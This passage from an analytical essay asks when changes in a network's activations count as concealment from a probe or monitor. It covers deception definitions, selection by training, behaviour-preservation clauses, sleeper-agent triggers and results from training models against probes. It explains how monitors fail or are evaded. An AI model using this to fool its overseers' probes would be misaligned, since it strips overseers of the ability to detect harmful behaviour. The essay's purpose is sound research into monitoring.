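None of the definitions so far depends on why the activations look the way they do. One network's activations might shift because it learned better French, and another's because training rewarded it for low scores on a probe. If the probe fails equally on both, neither guardedness nor the steganographic gap distinguishes them. Yet many people would say that only the second network is hiding something, because hiding requires a purpose. If a monitor fails for any other reason, they would say the monitor is faulty.

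The most precise theory supporting this view is about deception. Deception differs slightly from concealment, but its definitions are close enough to apply to activations one condition at a time.

### Deception in a small game

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, use a definition from earlier work by Ward and others. It applies to *structural causal games*, which are diagrams of cause and effect containing chance events, agents' decisions and agents' payoffs. An agent $S$ deceives a target $T$ about a proposition $\phi$ if:

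1. $S$ intentionally causes $T$'s decision
2. $T$ has a false belief about $\phi$
3. $S$ does not believe $\phi$.

The definition can apply to programs because belief and intention have behavioural tests. An agent believes $\phi$ if it acts as though it had observed that $\phi$ is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that $\phi$ is false. It intends an outcome if that outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another. To test this, we suppose the outcome will happen anyway and ask whether the agent would then be content with the other policy.

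In their example, a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and only the signaller knows which. It can defend or retreat. The target sees this choice and decides whether to attack, which it wants to do only if the signaller is weak. The signaller gets 2 points for escaping attack and 1 point for the action that suits its type (defending if strong, retreating if weak).

Suppose the target attacks whenever the signaller retreats. A weak signaller then gets 1 point for retreating and 2 for defending, so it defends. The target can no longer tell weak signallers from strong ones, and since nine in ten are strong, its best choice is not to attack any signaller that defends.

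When the signaller is weak, this meets all three conditions. The target acts as though it had seen a strong opponent and would have attacked a visibly weak one, so it has a false belief. If the target were certain not to attack, a weak signaller would get 3 points for retreating and only 2 for defending, so preventing the attack is its reason for defending. And it doesn't believe that it is strong. (By the behavioural test it has no belief about its strength at all, because it defends either way, but the third condition asks for no more than that.)

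### Who holds the false belief

Deception doesn't require language. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), people can deceive by packing a bag, wearing a police uniform or staying silent. So activations can't be ruled out as a means of deception just because they aren't statements. On the traditional definition, to deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Anything capable of having beliefs can be deceived, possibly including dogs and infants. A linear probe hardly has beliefs, so it is harder to identify a victim when the concealment is in activations.

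The overseer is a better candidate for the deceived party. Sahbane and colleagues count something as an agent if it would change its policy when its actions affected the world differently. A frozen probe would keep returning the same scores, whereas an overseer who learned that the scores had become useless would stop relying on them. The overseer therefore holds the belief, and the score is evidence for it. This can be true even if nobody reads individual scores, since a company that automatically releases every answer scoring below some threshold is treating those answers as sound. But if the scores are only logged, and nobody reads the log or relies on it, then nobody is deceived even if the probe fails badly.

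Some philosophers add that the false belief must come from evidence the deceiver produced. On this view, Andrew hasn't deceived Ben if he operates on Ben's brain to make him believe there are vampires in England. He has if Ben believes it after reading a book of false evidence that Andrew wrote. Activations can satisfy this requirement because they affect the overseer through the score.

It is less clear whether a low score gives the overseer a false belief or only fails to give a true one. Chisholm and Feehan distinguished these cases in 1977. In *positive* deception, a person acquires or keeps a false belief. In *negative* deception, the person loses or never acquires a true belief, for example because someone hid the part of the newspaper that reported an earthquake. Critics reply that hiding the newspaper only keeps the person "in the dark", which is different from giving them a false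 belief, just as not knowing the capital of Estonia is different from thinking that it is Riga.

Concealment looks more like hiding the newspaper, so one could define it as withholding information, without requiring a false belief. With monitors, however, withholding easily becomes deception, because overseers draw conclusions from a low score. Suppose 1 answer in 100 contains flawed code, and a probe flags 95% of the flawed answers and 1% of the sound ones. A low score then reduces the chance of a flaw to about 1 in 2,000. If training changes the activations so that the probe misses every flaw, the chance after a low score goes back to about 1 in 100. An overseer who doesn't know about the change still puts it at 1 in 2,000, which is a false belief. An overseer who knew the probe had stopped working would only be ignorant of whether the answer was flawed.

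### Whether a network can intend its activations

The condition on the deceiver's belief is easy to meet, perhaps too easy. A network that writes flawed code because an internal variable registers the flaw doesn't believe the code is sound, but neither does a network with no information about the code's quality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case in which Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is. Some philosophers say he has deceived her if the bridge is dangerous. But he can't have hidden its condition from her, because he didn't know it. Concealment therefore requires more than a missing belief. The concept must be present in the network, and arguably the network must use it.

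Intention is the hardest condition to apply to activations. A language model's actions are the words it writes, and its activations are how it arrives at them. The model doesn't choose its activations, just as people don't choose how their neurons fire. It can influence its later activations through what it writes, but the relevant case is two networks that write the same words and have different activations. If the decisions in the diagram are words, these networks have the same policy, so there is nothing for the test of intention to compare.

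We could redraw the diagram so that the pattern of activations is the decision. The test would then be to suppose that the monitor will return a low score whatever happens, and ask whether the pattern would change. If the weights are fixed, it wouldn't, because the network would compute exactly what it computed before. The pattern could change only if something kept adjusting the weights in response to the scores, which is what training does. So if anything intends a pattern of activations in this sense, it is the network together with its training process. Few people would say that an algorithm for adjusting weights has intentions, but the test shows that we should look for the purpose in the training process as well as the network.

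### Effects in place of intentions

One way to avoid the difficulty is to define deception by its effects. The survey *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) does this with a definition based on research into animal signals. Under this definition, a signal is deceptive if the sender gains, or could gain, from the receiver's action, the action is rational given what the receiver believes, and that belief conflicts with the sender's own. The definition leaves out intention but still refers to what the sender believes.

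For activations, the receiver could be the overseer or the monitoring system, because the survey allows an evaluation system to be a receiver. The action would be to leave the network alone. The gain might be a higher reward during training or continued use afterwards.

In the French example, learning better French also put the network's probe out of calibration. The probe now misses a flaw that the network represents internally, so the overseer sees a low score, reasonably concludes that nothing is wrong, and keeps the network in service. This case meets all three conditions, even though the miscalibration was an accident.

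The survey deals with a similar problem when it separates deception from hallucination, in which a model makes things up because it lacks the information. An invented reference may happen to impress a user, but this is deception only if it shows three signs of strategy:

- The signal becomes more likely as its benefit to the sender increases.
- It recurs reliably in similar contexts and strengthens over time.
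- Experiments show that it changes what the receiver believes and does, to the sender's benefit.

The last two signs help little with activations. A shift caused by learning French may be present on every input and may grow as training on French continues. Reversing it would change the scores, and with them the overseer's decisions. Only the first sign clearly separates this accident from a strategy. To check for it, we would have to vary how much training rewards a low score and see whether the activations change in response, which is the same experiment that the test of intention led to.

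### A history of selection

Biologists also study deceivers that have no intentions. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating flashes of another species and eat the males that respond. In *Deception*, Artiga and Paternotte (2017) explain such cases by the *function* of a trait, the effect that accounts for its existence. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts.

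On functional accounts, a state is deceptive if its function is to cause misinformation, or to stop someone from acquiring a particular piece of information, and it succeeds. A politician's lie gets this function from an intention, and a firefly's deceptive flash gets it from natural selection. *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception* (2024) applies the idea to people who mislead others without intending to. The result is not accidental if misleading was the function of their behaviour.

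This account avoids several of the problems above. It separates deception from error. A monkey's mistaken alarm call counts as an error because the call exists only because such calls usually do indicate predators. The account includes withholding, and it covers camouflage, such as the sea dragon's resemblance to seaweed, because it doesn't require a signal. The lack of a signal requirement also suits activations, which a network computes for its own later layers, not for a monitor. The account doesn't require the deceiver to benefit either, so nobody has to decide what would count as a benefit to a neural network. Artiga and Paternotte argue that deceivers usually gain and their targets usually lose, but that neither is essential, since people tell white lies that help the listener and sometimes leave the speaker worse off.

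Their paper isn't about neural networks, but it suggests a position between requiring intent and ignoring purpose. On this view, an activation pattern conceals a concept from a monitor if the monitor misses the concept and training favoured the pattern *because* the monitor missed it. Natural selection acts on a population, while training usually adjusts a single network, but in both processes a trait's effect can explain why the trait is present.

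Artiga and Paternotte also consider how much history a function needs. If a mutation suddenly made many animals misuse a signal, they would call it a collective error, because the effect of the misuse didn't cause it to spread. They answer the worry that deceptive traits change too fast to acquire functions by adopting Godfrey-Smith's view that a function depends on what has recently maintained a trait. Applied to training, these points imply that a pattern that appears through drift isn't concealment at first, but becomes concealment if training later preserves it because of the low scores it produces.

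### The matched network

Evidence for such a history requires comparing two copies of a network trained from the same starting point, on the same data and with the same reward, except that the monitor's score contributes to the reward of only one. Among cases in which the concept is present, $m_1$ is the share that the monitor misses in the network trained with the score, and $m_0$ is the share it misses in the other. The difference $m_1 - m_0$ estimates how much of the failure is due to including the score in the reward.

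Suppose a probe misses 5% of cases before training. After training, it misses 30% in the network trained without the score and 80% in the network trained with it. Ordinary drift would explain 25 points of the second network's 75-point increase, and the remaining 50 would be evidence of concealment.

Sahbane and colleagues ran a small version of roughly this comparison. One of their training methods cuts the causal path from the signaller's decision to the target's decision. In the war game, a signaller trained this way learned the honest policy, while one trained with the path intact learned the deceptive policy. But in a second game, where the signaller could earn points only by influencing the target, the same method prevented it from learning anything.

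The comparison is harder to interpret with real networks. Including a monitor in the reward may also discourage the bad behaviour itself, so the two networks may misbehave on different inputs, and the cases where the concept is present may not be comparable. Any extra penalty could also disturb training in ways unrelated to the monitor. A better control would give the second network penalties of the same size and frequency, but taken from unrelated episodes so that they don't depend on its own activations. Because training also involves chance, one pair of networks would be weak evidence.

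Selection can also happen outside the reward. A developer who trains twenty networks without the monitor in the reward, then releases the one with the lowest monitor scores, has still selected for low scores. Comparing a matched pair would not reveal this, since neither network's reward included the monitor. The developer would have to compare the released network with the other nineteen.

A more basic objection is that two networks could have identical weights and different histories. By the selection criterion, one might conceal a concept while the other merely had one that the monitor missed, although both would be equally dangerous. An auditor who received only the weights couldn't tell which was which. This is a serious objection for anyone who wants a definition to reflect how much risk a network poses now. The history is more useful for deciding what to do next. Fitting a new probe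 may be enough if the old one failed through drift, but if training favoured the failure, putting the new probe into the reward would create the same pressure again.

### Should developers train on a network's internals?

In 2026, safety researchers argued about whether developers should use interpretability tools, which are tools for explaining what happens inside a network, to train the network as well as to check it. The argument began with *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay by Goodfire, a company that develops such tools. The essay proposes breaking each training update into parts that people can label and choosing which parts the model learns. For example, training on arithmetic written in a pirate's voice would normally teach a model both arithmetic and pirate talk, but a developer could keep only the arithmetic.

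Goodfire concedes that training a model directly against a probe tends to teach the model to fool the probe, but says a modified method does better. To reduce hallucinations, it ran the probe on a frozen copy of the model and used the result as a reward for the model being trained. The company reports that its method kept working over billions of tokens of training, and that the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model's own activations.

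The selection criterion suggests why the frozen copy might help. The probe reads the copy's activations, so changes to the activations of the model in training are not rewarded unless they also affect what it writes. Training therefore does not directly favour activations that the probe misses. It could still favour text that misleads the frozen copy, but that would be concealment in an output, which the older definitions were written for.

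Critics called training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique". In the online discussion *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, they argue that optimisation pressure on an interpretability technique eventually degrades it. One participant argued that choosing among the parts of an update doesn't avoid the problem, because the pressure moves into whatever parts people don't understand. The critics would prefer to keep interpretability out of training and use it only as a test. If developers train on their tools and the bad behaviour remains, they may no longer be able to detect it.

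Defenders of the research think internals could help developers specify things that are hard to judge from behaviour, such as whether a model did the right thing only because it detected that someone was watching. All training optimises an imperfect stand-in for what people want. Developers accept this when they train on behaviour, and the defenders say only experiments can show whether training on internals is worse. A network generally learns whatever is easiest, so a training method only has to be harder to get around than the desired behaviour is to learn. The defenders also doubt that interpretability is yet reliable enough to serve as the final test. They worry more about refitting a probe throughout training than about using a frozen one, because refitting might produce a network that no similar probe can read.

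They sometimes add that developers already do something similar. A reward model, which scores another model's answers during training, often applies a linear readout to its own last layer, much as a probe does. But that readout usually uses activations from a network separate from the one being trained, so it is more like Goodfire's frozen copy than a probe on the network in training. Developers have used reward models without obvious harm to interpretability, but this is weak evidence about the riskier method.

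Others think the answer depends on how well a probe captures the features that matter. The risk is greater if the network can represent a feature differently without damaging its reasoning, and if the rest of its training strongly favors keeping the feature. Avoiding shutdown, for example, would help with almost any goal, so a linear probe would be poor protection against it. The earlier example of a bit stored as the product of two signs supports this, since the network needed only two extra units to recover the bit. A method that tracked something essential to the network's reasoning would probably keep working longer.

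Steven Byrnes offered human compassion as a case where the arrangement works. People seem to find it rewarding to *believe* that a friend is happy, even if the friend is far away, so the reward must depend on something inside their model of the world. Yet compassion doesn't disappear with age. A commenter on his later post, *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, suggested that it lasts because an accurate model of other people's feelings is useful for many other things, and a brain that distorted the model to collect the reward would do worse at those. As far as the commenter knew, researchers hadn't tried very hard to make probes robust in this way.

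On this argument, it matters why a monitor fails. Two monitors might each miss 10% of cases today, but if only one contributes to the reward, further training directly favors changes that make that one worse. The other may deteriorate too, but on the selection view its failures are errors as long as nobody selects for them. This is why a held-out test is valuable, and Goodfire hopes to preserve it by using different techniques for training and testing.

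The monitors used in training and the held-out monitors may fail together. If both depend on the same direction in the activations, a pattern that training favoured because the training monitors missed it will get past the held-out ones as well. It seems sensible to call a concept concealed from a held-out monitor too if that monitor misses it for the same reason as the one used in training. A stricter view would count the held-out monitor's failure as a side effect, because the pattern's function is to escape the training monitors. That seems too strict, since a moth whose colours evolved to fool birds is also camouflaged from an entomologist. An independent check therefore has to be kept out of the reward and also detect the concept in a different way from the training monitors.

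## What has to stay the same for a change to count as concealment

Suppose a network wrote flawed code and a probe flagged it. After further training, the probe's scores fall. The network may now write sound code, in which case the training worked and the probe is still accurate. Or it may write flawed code as often as before, and the probe now misses it. A definition based only on the fall in scores would count both cases as concealment, even though the network in the first case has stopped writing flawed code.

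Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024) avoid this in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* with a condition about the text. They call an activation *obfuscated* against a monitor if the monitor's score is low even though the concept it should detect is clearly present in the input or in what the network writes. This is enough to judge a single activation, but judging a change from one network to another requires a condition that covers both networks. The change counts as concealment only if the relevant behaviour stays the same. How this *behaviour-preservation clause* applies depends almost entirely on what "relevant" and "same" mean.

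Definitions written for outputs have no exact counterpart to the requirement that the network's text stay the same. Cachin's warden inspects the letter, so requiring the letter to stay the same would leave nowhere to put the message. The closest parallel is the coin-flip task of Anwar and colleagues, where the reasoning said "Sun" instead of "heads" but still led to an answer. The answer comes after the inspected reasoning, much as a network's text comes after its activations. But their definition doesn't require the answer to stay the same, because the gap it measures is between two agents who receive the same signal, not between two versions of a signal.

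### Four readings of the clause

One reading is that the network must give the same probabilities to the same continuations. Further training nearly always changes these a little, so the reading needs a tolerance. Let $p_0(y \mid x)$ and $p_1(y \mid x)$ be the probabilities of the next token $y$ after the text $x$, before and after the change. The usual measure is the KL divergence, another name for the relative entropy that Cachin applied to letters. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, average it over inputs, and the clause would then require

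$$d_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_0, p_1) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_y p_0(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{p_0(y \mid x)}{p_1(y \mid x)}\right] \le \varepsilon$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. Both networks have to process the same text, because otherwise one early difference in wording would affect every later comparison.

A second reading requires only the same success at the task, such as the same accuracy on a set of questions. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, note that this comparison is popular because it uses only two numbers, but that it obscures finer differences for the same reason. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, studied compression, which reduces the memory or computation a model needs, for instance by storing its weights less precisely. Six compression methods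 changed accuracy by at most 2 percentage points, yet up to 13.6% of answers switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The models were less sure of their wrong answers, so those changed more often, and enough of them became right to offset the right answers that became wrong.

The same success can therefore go with quite different outputs, and the reverse also happens. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compared two ways of removing weights from one model. Both produced a KL divergence of 0.10 nats on school mathematics problems, but one lowered accuracy by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8.

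Requiring success to stay the same could also exclude cases that most people would call concealment. Bailey and colleagues found that monitors can miss harmful behaviour that persists, though performance on a harder task fell. A network that is just as harmful but writes worse database queries would fail this requirement, yet that seems a poor reason to conclude that it is hiding nothing.

A third reading requires only that the behaviour the monitor is supposed to detect stay the same. Let $B_0(x)$ and $B_1(x)$ be 1 if the behaviour occurs on input $x$ before and after the change, and 0 if not. A lenient version requires the averages of $B_0$ and $B_1$ to match. A stricter one limits the share of inputs on which they differ. A network that writes flawed code for 1% of requests before training and for a different 1% afterwards passes the lenient version and fails the stricter one. We should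 prefer the stricter version when asking why a probe's score fell on a particular request, and the lenient one when we care about the overall amount of flawed code. Both versions require someone to recognise the behaviour in the output, at least during testing.

The last reading is about how the network responds when someone alters its input. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022) calls two models mechanistically similar if their predictions are unaffected by the same set of interventions on the factors behind an image, such as an object's shape or the background. If one classifier recognises boats by their shape and another by the water around them, they agree on ordinary photographs but disagree about a boat on a lawn. The paper also proves that a model unaffected by each of two interventions is unaffected by both together, so a tester doesn't have to try every combination.

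Under this definition alone, two classifiers that both ignore the background could disagree about every boat. It makes more sense for the clause on what must stay the same to require that both networks give the same answers to the altered inputs. A stricter clause could also require that they respond the same way to interchange interventions on activations. But if the tester kept the old alignment map, a network that encoded the concept differently would fail this test, and the clause would exclude the change it was meant to include.

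### Two changes with the same drop in alerts

A small example shows how badly the choice of reading can go wrong. A network answers 10,000 coding requests and puts a security hole in 100 of the answers. A probe flags 90 of those 100 and, for simplicity, no sound answers. The network begins 90% of its answers with "Here is the code" and 10% with "Sure", whether or not the code is sound.

After change A, only 10 answers have a security hole, and the answers are otherwise unchanged. The probe flags 9 of the 10. After change B, the same 100 requests get flawed code, but the probe flags only 9 of those answers. The way the network begins its answers has also reversed, and 90% of them now start with "Sure".

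| | Before | After change A | After change B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed answers | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| Answers the probe flags | 90 | 9 | 9 |
| Flawed answers the probe misses | 10% | 10% | 91% |
| KL divergence per answer | | 0.014 nats | 1.76 nats |
| Same output distribution, within 0.05 nats? | | yes | no |
| Same monitored behaviour? | | no | yes |

The divergence for change A comes from the flawed answers, whose share fell from 1% to 0.1%:

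$$0.01 \ln\frac{0.01}{0.001} + 0.99 \ln\frac{0.99}{0.999} \approx 0.014$$

For change B it comes entirely from the opening words: $0.9 \ln 9 + 0.1 \ln\tfrac{1}{9} \approx 1.76$.

An overseer who saw only the number of alerts would see it fall from 90 to 9 under both changes. If concealment means that alerts fall while the output distribution stays similar, both changes are misclassified. Change A counts as concealment although it is a real improvement, and change B doesn't count because a harmless greeting makes its output distribution different. Requiring the same monitored behaviour instead classifies both correctly. Requiring the same task success doesn't distinguish the changes if success means passing the user's tests and those tests don't check for security holes.

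The KL divergence gives the wrong result here because it weights differences in wording by their probability, not their importance. Lowering the tolerance to 0.01 nats would correct the result for change A, but a change in an even rarer behaviour would still fall within the tolerance.

### Identical outputs are not enough

*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) uses *functional equivalence* to mean identical outputs for every possible input. Requiring this satisfies the clause on all four readings, at least when the interventions are on the input, but it also lets in changes that nobody would call concealment.

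Take a network with one hidden layer, whose units each compute a weighted sum and apply a function $\sigma$:

$$f(x) = \sum_j a_j\,\sigma(w_j^{\top}x + b_j)$$

If we renumber the units and move each unit's weights along with it, the activations come out in a different order but $f$ stays the same, because the order of the terms in a sum doesn't matter. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) calls this permutation symmetry. After the renumbering, a frozen probe that gives most of its weight to unit 7 may be reading a unit that has nothing to do with the probe's concept.

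Rescaling is the other standard example. For any positive $\alpha$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha z) = \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, so we can multiply a unit's incoming weights and its constant by $\alpha$ and divide its outgoing weight by $\alpha$ without changing its contribution. If the unit's activation is 2 and its outgoing weight is 3, it contributes 6. With $\alpha = 1/4$, the activation becomes 0.5 and the outgoing weight becomes 12, so the contribution is still 6. A frozen probe with its threshold at 1 now classifies the unit differently, although the network's output is the same. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) explains that renumbering works with any $\sigma$ that acts on each unit separately, whereas rescaling depends on the ReLU property above.

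This is like replacing a Fahrenheit thermometer with a Celsius one. The old danger mark is now in the wrong place, but nothing is hidden. So the clause needs a second requirement, such as that the monitors can no longer decode content they could decode before.

Another option is to list the transformations that count as relabelling. Klabunde and colleagues describe the usual candidates: renumbering units, rotating or reflecting the activations, multiplying them all by one positive number, shifting them by a constant vector, and applying any invertible linear map. In the earlier example, a network stored a bit $Z$ as $Z$, as $Z + 3$, or as two signs whose product is $Z$. Adding 3 is a relabelling if the list includes constant shifts. Splitting the bit into two signs isn't a relabelling under any of these transformations, because no linear map or shift turns the two signs back into $Z$.

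Researchers disagree about which changes should count as relabelling. According to Klabunde and colleagues, Raghu and others argued for including every invertible linear map, because a following linear layer can undo it. Kornblith and others objected that this makes all full-rank representations equivalent when there are more coordinates than examples. This objection matters to an overseer because activations often have thousands of coordinates, and with only a few hundred test inputs nearly any change would pass as a relabelling.

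Identical outputs do give one useful guarantee about the last layer. A language model computes the probability of each token from the product of its final activation $f(x)$ with a vector for that token. Suppose two networks give exactly the same probabilities everywhere, and the activations and token vectors of one of them vary in every direction of the space. A known theorem, which Nielsen and colleagues restate and prove, then gives an invertible matrix $A$ with

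$$f_0(x) = A f_1(x) \quad \text{for every } x$$

A linear probe with weights $w$ on the old network therefore has an exact equivalent on the new one, with weights $A^{\top}w$. If a linear probe could read a concept from the final activation before the change, some linear probe still can. This is not guaranteed for earlier layers, where a network can split a bit into two signs and then multiply them to recover the bit before the final activation.

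### How much difference to tolerate

The guarantee fails if we allow any tolerance. Nielsen and colleagues prove that for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there are two networks with a KL divergence below $\varepsilon$ whose final activations are far from being linear transformations of each other. In their construction, both networks give the same token the highest probability on each input but arrange the remaining tokens differently around it. Lengthening the token vectors gives that token nearly all the probability in both networks. The divergence then shrinks towards zero, because the remaining tokens have almost no probability, while the activations stay as different as they were.

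This only proves that such pairs exist, but the researchers also found that image classifiers that performed similarly well sometimes had substantially different representations. They define another distance between output distributions, for which closeness does imply similar representations. An overseer could use that distance to make the clause restrict activations as well as behaviour, but this would partly defeat the clause's purpose, which is to hold behaviour fixed while activations change.

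A more practical concern is that a tolerance on the average lets in rare behaviour. Suppose a new network acts like the old one except that, in a fraction $\alpha$ of cases, it does something to which the old network gave a tiny probability $q$. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give the approximation

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_1 \,\|\, p_0) \approx \alpha \ln\frac{\alpha}{q}$$

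when $\alpha$ is small but much larger than $q$. If the behaviour goes from one answer in a million to one in a thousand, this comes to about 0.007 nats. A tolerance of 0.01 nats would treat the two networks as the same, although one of them does the thing a thousand times as often.

The order of the two distributions also matters. The formula above puts the new network first. With the old network first, as in the clause, the same change comes to only about 0.001 nats, because the old network almost never produces the answers on which the two differ. But if the new network completely stops doing something the old one did, the divergence is infinite. In that order, the divergence is therefore very sensitive to lost behaviour and barely sensitive to new behaviour, which is the opposite of what most safety purposes require.

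Whether a small KL divergence can still allow great harm depends on how harm is distributed. Kwa and colleagues prove that when a quantity is heavy-tailed, meaning its extreme values are not very rare, a change with an arbitrarily small KL divergence can raise its average by any amount. A small divergence changes the average only slightly if the quantity is light-tailed. They studied the rewards used in training, but the theorem covers any numerical quantity. If a handful of answers could do nearly all the damage, a limit on KL divergence would not limit the expected damage.

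Even for ordinary behaviour, KL divergence is hard to interpret. Felicio measured how often a model's most likely next token changed in 802 altered copies of 19 models. This rate was roughly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence, but the factor ranged from 0.130 to 0.565 depending on the model and the text. A divergence of 0.01 nats could therefore mean that anywhere from 1.3% to 5.7% of the top tokens had changed. Much of this variation arises because KL divergence is an average over tokens. In mathematics problems, most tokens are nearly certain and a few account for most of the divergence.

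The total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities, was much easier to interpret. The share of top tokens that changed was typically about 1.05 times the average distance, so an average distance of 0.02 means that about 2% of top tokens changed. This distance would be a better choice for the clause if the point is to limit visible differences. However, Felicio tested mainly compression and warns that the relationship has to be checked for fine-tuning.

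Small differences per token also add up. If 1% of a model's top tokens change, independently of one another, a 200-token answer has a 13% chance of containing no change. Averaging per token makes a rare behaviour look smaller. Spread over 200 tokens, the 0.014 nats of change A become 0.00007 nats per token, which would pass almost any test.

### Which inputs to test

Every reading needs a set of inputs, and a poor set can make very different networks look the same. Klabunde and colleagues warn that close agreement on one set may only mean that its inputs were easy, and that unfamiliar inputs tend to reveal differences. Dutta and colleagues found that one compression method changed 8% to 16% of answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right on a hard exam, but only 3% to 6% on an easier test.

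The sleeper agents described earlier are a worse case, because they insert security holes only when the prompt gives the year as 2024. If tested only on prompts that give the year as 2023, such a model would look the same as one that never inserts security holes. A larger random sample can still miss a rare trigger. If a trigger occurs in one prompt in 100,000, a sample of 10,000 prompts has a 90% chance of not containing it.

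Finding such a difference takes much less effort if the tester deliberately alters the inputs and thinks of the right alteration. Changing the year in a few dozen prompts would expose the sleeper agent. Nobody can try every alteration, so anyone who claims that behaviour stayed the same should state which inputs and alterations the claim covers. The inputs should also include plenty of cases where the monitored behaviour occurs. If there are none, the clause holds trivially, and the test doesn't show whether a monitor would miss the behaviour.

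### Changed text and changed encoding

A monitor's score can fall because the network now writes different text, or because it turns the same text into different activations. Here, a network's *encoding* is the way it maps a given text to activations at the layer the monitor reads. *The Obfuscation Atlas* similarly distinguishes two ways a network can remain deceptive without triggering a detector. Its text can change, or the text can stay deceptive while the activations change.

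The next table shows whether each view counts each combination of the two kinds of change as new concealment. The entries apply when the monitored behaviour continues, later layers still use the concept, and the monitor class is all linear probes on one layer, including newly trained ones.

| Text | Encoding | Steganographic gap | Monitor class | Causal view | Aim view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
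| same | same | no | no | no | no |
| same | changed, but a new linear probe works | no | no | no | if training favoured it for its low scores |
| same | changed, and no linear probe works | yes | yes | if a false explanation passes the overseer's tests | if training favoured it for its low scores |
| changed | same | if no linear probe works on the new text | if no linear probe works on the new text | if a false explanation passes the overseer's tests | if training favoured the text for its low scores |
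| changed | changed | if no linear probe works on the new text | if no linear probe works on the new text | if a false explanation passes the overseer's tests | if training favoured either change for its low scores |

A change counts as concealment only on the aim view if a new probe would still work. The aim view is also the only one on which a change that defeats every linear probe by accident is not concealment. The second difference matters in practice because *The Obfuscation Atlas* found that representation drift stopped activations from triggering the detector, whether or not training penalised detection. That drift would be a failure of the monitor on the aim view, but it could be concealment on the monitor-class view.

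The steganographic gap may give a "yes" only because linear probes are weak. A "no" in the first row means only that nothing new has happened. On the monitor-class view, a concept that linear probes could never read was always hidden from them. On the aim view, an old pattern can also become concealment if later training preserves it because it scores low.

If the text has changed but the encoding has not, any given text still produces the same activations at the monitored layer. If the linear probes fail on the new text, they would therefore have failed on it in the old network too. The network has started to produce text in an existing blind spot, which testing the monitor on more varied text might have revealed. Klabunde and colleagues observe that when two networks' outputs differ, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer accounts for the whole difference.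 An unchanged encoding at the monitored layer therefore doesn't mean that the rest of the network is unchanged.

How the clause is read matters especially when the text changes. If the output distribution has to stay the same, a large enough change in text cannot count as concealment, whatever the monitor misses. This would exclude many cases. *RL-Obfuscation* (Gupta and Jenner, 2025) found that changed text explained about 70% of the missed detections it studied, and that changed activations on identical text explained a smaller part.

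For an overseer, the best definition probably requires the monitored behaviour to continue on the same inputs, even if the wording of the outputs changes. The overseer can then give identical text to the old and new networks and compare the monitor's scores. Any fall that remains when the text is identical is due to the encoding, and only that part of the fall raises a problem that definitions written for outputs don't already cover.

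## Which monitor counts: the original probe or a retrained one

Suppose an overseer gives the same text to the old and new networks and finds that the probe's scores fell because the encoding changed. The overseer can then train another probe on the new network's activations. If the retrained probe detects flawed code as well as the original once did, it is unclear whether the network ever concealed anything. The original probe, left unchanged, still misses nearly every flaw. But anyone with a retrained probe can find the flaws, so the original probe may just be out of date.

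Three studies followed probes through a network's training, then fitted new probes to see what information the new ones could still detect. The original probes failed in several ways, some of which look much more like concealment than others.

### When only the scores shift

The most direct test is in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026). The researchers took two models that readily answer harmful requests: Mistral 7B Instruct, and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct with its refusals removed. They fitted probes to 750 harmful and 750 benign answers from a public dataset, then fine-tuned each model for 50 steps. At each step the model wrote answers and a probe scored every token. With a single probe, the training loss was

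$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{T}} \max\big(0,\; 1+z(h_t)\big) + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

Here $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of tokens in the answers, and $z(h_t)$ is the probe's score for token $t$, which is positive if the probe classifies the token as harmful. The first term reaches zero when every token scores −1 or lower. The second term penalises changes in how the model answers ordinary requests. No part of the loss measures whether the answers are actually harmful.

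The researchers compared three regimes. In the frozen regime, the probe never changed. In the continuously updated regime, they trained it further on the current model's activations after every step. In the retrained regime, they replaced it after every step with a new probe trained from scratch.

With frozen probes, the probe term fell to zero, but the harmfulness of the models' answers stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The probe's average scores for harmful and benign answers both fell until it flagged no harmful answers, although the two groups were still easy to separate. This resembles the earlier example of a network that stores $Z + 3$ instead of $Z$. In the other two regimes, the models became much less harmful, so they fail the behaviour-preservation clause and aren't candidates for concealment.

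The researchers fitted a new linear probe to each model after training. The table shows the new probe's AUROC at the best layer. The researchers had trained some models against a group of 16 nonlinear probes instead of one linear probe.

| Probes used in training | Regime | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (original model) | | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| one linear | frozen | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| one linear | continuously updated | 0.87 | 0.90 |
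| one linear | retrained | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 16 nonlinear | frozen | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| 16 nonlinear | continuously updated | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| 16 nonlinear | retrained | 0.84 | 0.86 |

New probes did about as well after training as before, even in the frozen regime. In a separate dishonesty experiment with Qwen3-14B, the AUROC was 0.99 before training and 0.98 or 0.99 after training against updated probes.

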